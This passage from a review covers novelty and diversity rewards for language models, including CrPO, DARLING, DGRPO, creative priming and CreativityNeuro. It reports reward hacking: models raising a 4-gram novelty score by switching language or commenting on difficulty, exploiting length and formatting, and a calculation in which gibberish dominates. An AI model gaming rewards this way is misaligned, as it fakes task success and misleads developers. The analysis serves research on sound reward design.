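Citations measure use rather than novelty. Scientists may cite a convenient dataset thousands of times although it contains no new idea, and ignore a new idea that is hard to apply. Chen and colleagues chose papers with at least ten citations as starting points for their tasks, but excluded surveys and benchmarks, which can collect many citations without proposing a method.

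Citation counts also depend on a paper's age and field. For RQ-Bench, Sinhahajari and colleagues took papers published between January 2025 and April 2026 and kept the most-cited tenth in each subfield. Suppose two of these papers each gain two citations a month. By April 2026, the one from January 2025 has 30 citations and the one from March 2026 has two. A fair comparison requires papers from the same field and month, and enough time for citations to accumulate.

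The main difficulty with generated ideas is that they have no citations until someone carries them out and publishes the results. By then, the citation count also reflects how well the researchers did the work and how well known they are. A model could predict the citations in advance, but researchers would then have to validate that model too.

Some methods instead use a paper's own references, which are available immediately. Schopf and Färber describe early scores that treated a paper as novel if it cited an unusual combination of earlier work. Such a score can't detect an old idea presented with a new set of references, and a language model could raise it by citing unrelated papers.

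## Training and steering models with novelty scores

A flawed novelty score does limited harm if researchers only use it to measure outputs. But training a model on the score makes the model more likely to produce whatever scores well, including outputs whose high scores are errors.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are gibberish that a novelty score wrongly rates 1, while every other answer gets 0. As a measurement, this raises the average by only 0.01. But in reinforcement learning with the usual penalty, of strength *β*, for moving away from the original model, the ideal result is:

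new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward/*β*)

If *β* is 0.2, each gibberish answer becomes 148 times more likely relative to other answers, and gibberish makes up 60% of the output. Developers therefore combine novelty or diversity with a measure of quality.

### Weighting people's preferences

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, start from direct preference optimisation and multiply the loss for each pair of better and worse answers by a weight *w*:

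loss = −*w* × log σ(*β* log(*p*(better)/*p*₀(better)) − *β* log(*p*(worse)/*p*₀(worse)))

Here *p* is the model's current probability of an answer, *p*₀ is the probability before this training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the better answer. A pair with a weight of 0.8 has four times the influence of one with a weight of 0.2.

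John Joon Young Chung and colleagues (2025) had already trained models for creative writing with the better answer's diversity as the weight. According to Ismayilzada and colleagues, this increased diversity with little loss of quality. Their own weight is a sum of four scores for the better answer, each with an adjustable multiplier:

- Diversity is its average semantic distance from other preferred answers to the same prompt.
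- "Novelty" is the difference between its divergent semantic integration (DSI) score and that of the other preferred answers.
- Surprise is its perplexity to another language model.
- Quality is the score from a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer.

This use of "novelty" is unusual because the formula ignores the direction of the difference. If the comparison answers have a DSI of 0.80, answers with 0.70 and 0.90 count as equally novel, even though the words in the 0.70 answer are unusually close in meaning.

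The design leaves little room for gaming because the model learns from answers that people wrote and other people rated. It learns to favor a nonsensical answer only if raters preferred that answer to another. The training data contained about 42,000 pairs from more than 30 creativity tests.

The automatic results are partly circular, because Ismayilzada and colleagues measured diversity, novelty and surprise with the same formulas they had used as training weights. On *NoveltyBench*, a separate check, the trained models gave more varied answers than existing models did. However, ordinary preference training on the same data, without the weights, also beat existing models on the researchers' own tests, so some of the improvement came from the human data.

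People also made 320 blind comparisons of sentence completions. The version weighted for diversity, novelty and surprise beat all four baselines, including GPT-4o. But the comparisons used only four prompts, and each of the 20 model pairings was compared only about 16 times, so each win rate has a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points.

The researchers noticed that their models gave more unsafe or toxic answers, even to prompts that did not ask for them. They did not measure the increase, and the weights may not have caused it, because the data included tests of malevolent creativity.

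### Multiplying quality by diversity

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, let the model learn from its own answers. Their method, DARLING, has the model write eight answers to each prompt. A reward model scores their quality, and a classifier decides which answers are equivalent. For answer *i* among *n*:

reward = quality of *i* × (number of other answers that differ from *i*)/(*n* − 1)

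Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, all with a quality of 0.9, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from only two of the three other jokes, so its reward is two-thirds of 0.9, or 0.6, while the remaining jokes get 0.9. The average is 0.75, so training makes the repeated pun less likely. The reward depends only on the quality of the jokes and how much they differ from each other, so four different old jokes would earn as much as four equally good new ones.

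The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Before this training, the model gave 5.28 different answers out of 10 on *NoveltyBench* and had a win rate of 31.9%. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The arrows show the effect of omitting a standard step that divides each group's reward differences by their standard deviation.

| Reward | Different answers out of 10 | Win rate |
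|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2.08 → 2.28 | 48.7% → 52.6% |
| Quality × share of unique 4-grams | 2.79 → 3.59 | 48.5% → 53.8% |
| Quality × diversity (DARLING) | 3.35 → 5.49 | 51.6% → 55.2% |

Training for quality alone removed more than half of the model's variety, while training with DARLING preserved it. With the larger Llama 3.3 70B, DARLING raised the number of different answers from 2.95 to 4.26.

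Li and colleagues also conclude that rewarding diversity improves quality, but their main comparison exaggerates this effect because it applies the standard step to quality-only training but not to DARLING. When neither uses the step, DARLING's lead in win rate falls from 6.4 points to 2.6.

No human raters confirmed these gains. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality, and DARLING's classifier was trained on the same labelled pairs as the classifier *NoveltyBench* uses to count different answers. Any errors the two classifiers share would make the gain look larger than it is.

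Competition mathematics was a more independent test because software could check the answers. Compared with quality-only training, DARLING raised the share of problems that two Qwen3 models solved on the first attempt by 1.9 and 3.5 percentage points. The share solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points. The models evidently tried more useful approaches, but these results don't show that any approach was new.

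*NoveltyBench* can also credit differences that a user did not want. In one prompt, the user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says they don't need the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, with a long justification each time. Li and colleagues call the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ.

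Another approach changes which answers the model learns from. As Li and colleagues describe it, *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) trains the model to prefer the most diverse of the high-quality answers over the least diverse answer. In their test, the 8B model trained this way gave 4.34 different answers out of 10, but its win rate of 43.5% was lower than with quality-only training.

### How models gamed the rewards

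Li and colleagues also tested a simpler measure in place of DARLING's classifier, the share of an answer's 4-grams that appear in none of the other answers. On mathematics problems, the model often raised this share by writing in another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. Trained this way, the model solved 22.5% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 23.4% after training on quality alone and 26.9% after DARLING.

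Multiplying by quality did not prevent this, because the quality check tested only whether the answer was correct. For example, a plain, correct solution in which 40% of the 4-grams are unique would get a reward of 0.4. If a detour into another language raised that share to 70%, the reward would rise to 0.7, although the mathematics would be the same.

Training for novelty can also change the style of a model's answers. Albalak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DARLING and with a similar method, DGRPO, which measures diversity by the distance between embeddings. They added a reward for novelty, measured as distance from the original model's answers. DGRPO cut the average answer from 261 tokens to 23, while DARLING lengthened it to 410 and doubled the share of answers containing lists from 43% to 86%. When asked to name a UFC (mixed martial arts) fighter, the DGRPO model gave only a name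 and nickname, while the DARLING model gave the same name with a bulleted analysis.

Both changes move an answer away from the original in embedding space without requiring a new idea. Albalak and colleagues conclude that much of DARLING's apparent novelty is a change of style.

The way each method uses quality scores may explain why the two models moved in opposite directions. DGRPO passes the reward model's score through a function that levels off, so a barely acceptable answer earns nearly the maximum score. DARLING uses the raw score, which keeps rising if the reward model gives higher scores to longer, formatted answers. The researchers did not test this explanation.

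These cases show models exploiting odd wording, length and formatting. The opening example, in which gibberish takes over, is only a calculation. Likewise, the greedy word-picking program's high DAT scores don't show that a model trained on that test would learn to pick words the same way.

Researchers have tried several safeguards. Li and colleagues found that a classifier that compares meanings worked better than 4-grams. It is less clear whether multiplying rewards is better than adding them. When Li and colleagues put the two rewards on the same scale and added them, the model gave 5.23 different answers, compared with 5.49 when they multiplied them, and did about equally well on creative-writing prompts. Albalak and colleagues measured novelty after training with a different embedding model from the one used for the reward, which helps detect whether a model has learned one embedding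 model's quirks. This doesn't catch shortcuts that work on both embedding models, such as very short answers, so they also checked length and formatting.

### Training a model to write hints

Albalak and colleagues argue that training on successful answers has a built-in limit, because an answer stops being new once the model has given it, yet training makes the model more likely to repeat it. They call this the creative paradox. Their alternative, creative priming, trains one model to write a short hint, or primer, for each request. A second model, which stays unchanged during training, uses the request and the primer to write the answer.

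One request was to describe a time traveller's first impression of a new era. Given a primer that suggested focusing on a single object that shouldn't exist there, the model described an obsidian tablet with glowing metal strands inside it.

The reward for a primer is the product of six scores, each between 0 and 1. Three concern the answers it leads to:

- how novel and good they are on average
- how much they differ from each other
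- how much they differ from answers produced with other primers

The other three concern the primer itself. One is an LLM judge's rating of how specific and useful the primer is. The other two are distances that reward it for differing from other primers for the same request and from primers for other requests.

The researchers call a system creative if it reliably produces answers that are individually creative and differ from each other. To measure this, they collect 64 answers to each *NoveltyBench* prompt, discard any that are too similar to the model's ordinary answers or worse than those answers are on average, and count the different answers that remain. All the trained methods in the table received the extra reward for novelty.

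| Method | Quality out of 100 | Different answers out of 64 | Different answers after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming without training | 91.7 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| DGRPO | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Trained priming | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Priming has an advantage in this test because each of its 64 answers starts from a different primer, while the other methods answer the same prompt every time. The untrained version has this advantage too, so training explains most of the improvement. But the test measured novelty only as distance from the model's own ordinary answers, and a large Qwen model judged quality, with no human ratings of either.

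The evidence for the paradox itself is weaker. When Albalak and colleagues increased the number of answers that DGRPO sampled per prompt from 8 to 64, novelty kept rising, but quality fell to 69.1 and the filtered scores peaked at 32 answers. These results fit their argument, but they also fit the simpler explanation that DGRPO had become better at exploiting a flawed reward. A reward with fewer loopholes might not produce the same peak.

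The trained primer also worked with four commercial models that were not used in its training. Priming raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2.8 to 28.5 different answers out of 64, and its judged quality rose from 90.2 to 94.3. Verbalized sampling, which needs no training, produced more different answers than priming on two of the four models. After filtering, priming did better on all four, and combining the two methods worked best.

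Albalak and colleagues also cite designs from 2026, including CreativeInstruct, which teaches a model when to switch to a more creative style within an answer.

### Strengthening selected weights

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, change a model's weights without training it. Weights are the adjustable numbers that a model multiplies its internal signals by. The method has three steps:

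1. The model reads ten creative instructions, such as "Surprise me", and ten ordinary ones, such as "Be precise". For each set, a weight's importance is its absolute size times the size of the signal it receives, summed over all tokens.
2. The program selects weights that rank in the top share for the creative instructions but not for the ordinary ones.
3. It multiplies each selected weight by 1 + *α*.

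For example, a weight of −0.5 that receives signals of 2 and 4 has an importance of 3. If the program selects it and *α* is 0.5, the weight becomes −0.75.

The method needs no scored answers, but the researchers used DAT scores to tune it. They tried at least 96 combinations of instructions and settings on each of six small models and kept the one that scored highest. The gains of up to 14 percentile points on the human scale are therefore probably somewhat inflated by luck.

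The better evidence comes from 720 people who rated answers to two other tasks, the Alternate Uses Task and the Task Task. The Task Task requires a game-show challenge in three or four sentences. Half of the raters judged answers produced with CreativityNeuro, and the other half judged answers produced with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals instead of changing its weights.

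CreativityNeuro raised originality by an average of 0.36 standard deviations on alternate uses and 0.40 on the game-show challenges. The gain on alternate uses was significant for four of the six models. Overall creativity on the challenges rose by 0.24. The uses that the models suggested became less useful, and their accuracy on a general-knowledge exam fell by about 3 percentage points.

These gains extend beyond word lists, but only to single sentences or short paragraphs. Each comparison used just 20 original and 20 altered answers. Using many raters makes the scores for those answers more precise, but doesn't show how well the method would work on other answers.

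Activation steering reached an average DAT percentile of 93.9, close to CreativityNeuro's 94.1, but it did not reliably improve the human ratings. Two changes to a model can therefore raise its DAT score about equally and still affect other tasks differently, so a developer can't choose between them using the DAT alone.

### Searching for ideas that researchers would miss

A novelty score can also guide a search instead of changing a model. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) looked for sensible research directions that current researchers are unlikely to propose. They reduced 16,068 papers on language models to 273 recurring ideas, such as a training technique or a way of testing models, and scored all 3.35 million combinations of three.

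One small model learned which ideas tend to appear in the same paper, which gives a coherence score. Another learned to match authors with ideas from their own work. A combination is "available" if it lies close to the work of several authors, so that one unusually broad researcher can't make it count as available. The program ranks combinations by:

score = (1 − *b*) × coherence − *b* × availability

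Both values are standardised, and *b* controls how strongly the search avoids familiar combinations. The researchers set *b* to 0.7 and had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the top 300 combinations into short proposals.

One measure of the effective number of distinct ideas gave 225 for the 300 combinations. It gave 57 when Claude chose the combinations itself in separate requests, 198 when Claude chose them in a single long request, and 250 for random combinations.

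In a blind test with ten human raters, the method's proposals and Claude's tied at 4.03 for overall quality, while proposals based on random combinations scored 3.75. The test was too small to detect modest differences, with ten proposals per method and one rating per proposal. The 3.75 for random combinations suggests that Claude can write a respectable proposal around almost any three ideas, which makes it hard to judge the search from the proposals alone.

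Artiles and colleagues therefore rebuilt the system with papers from before 2025 and checked whether its top 10,000 combinations appeared in papers from 2025. They focused on 1,411 combinations whose three ideas had never appeared together in an earlier paper. They found 29 of these using coherence alone and 40 with *b* set to 0.4, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

At 0.6, the number fell to 16, only slightly above chance. The proposals came from a search at 0.7, so the best evidence for the method comes from a milder version of it. The researchers reply that unfamiliar directions may take longer than a year to appear in print, which is reasonable but untested. Two of them co-founded Tiptree, which sells research-discovery tools and funded the work.

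The researchers acknowledge that low availability is also ambiguous. A community may leave a combination unexplored because nobody has thought of it, or because people have thought of it and consider it unsafe. The score can't distinguish these cases, so the researchers recommend a separate safety analysis before anyone applies the method in fields where research could help cause harm.
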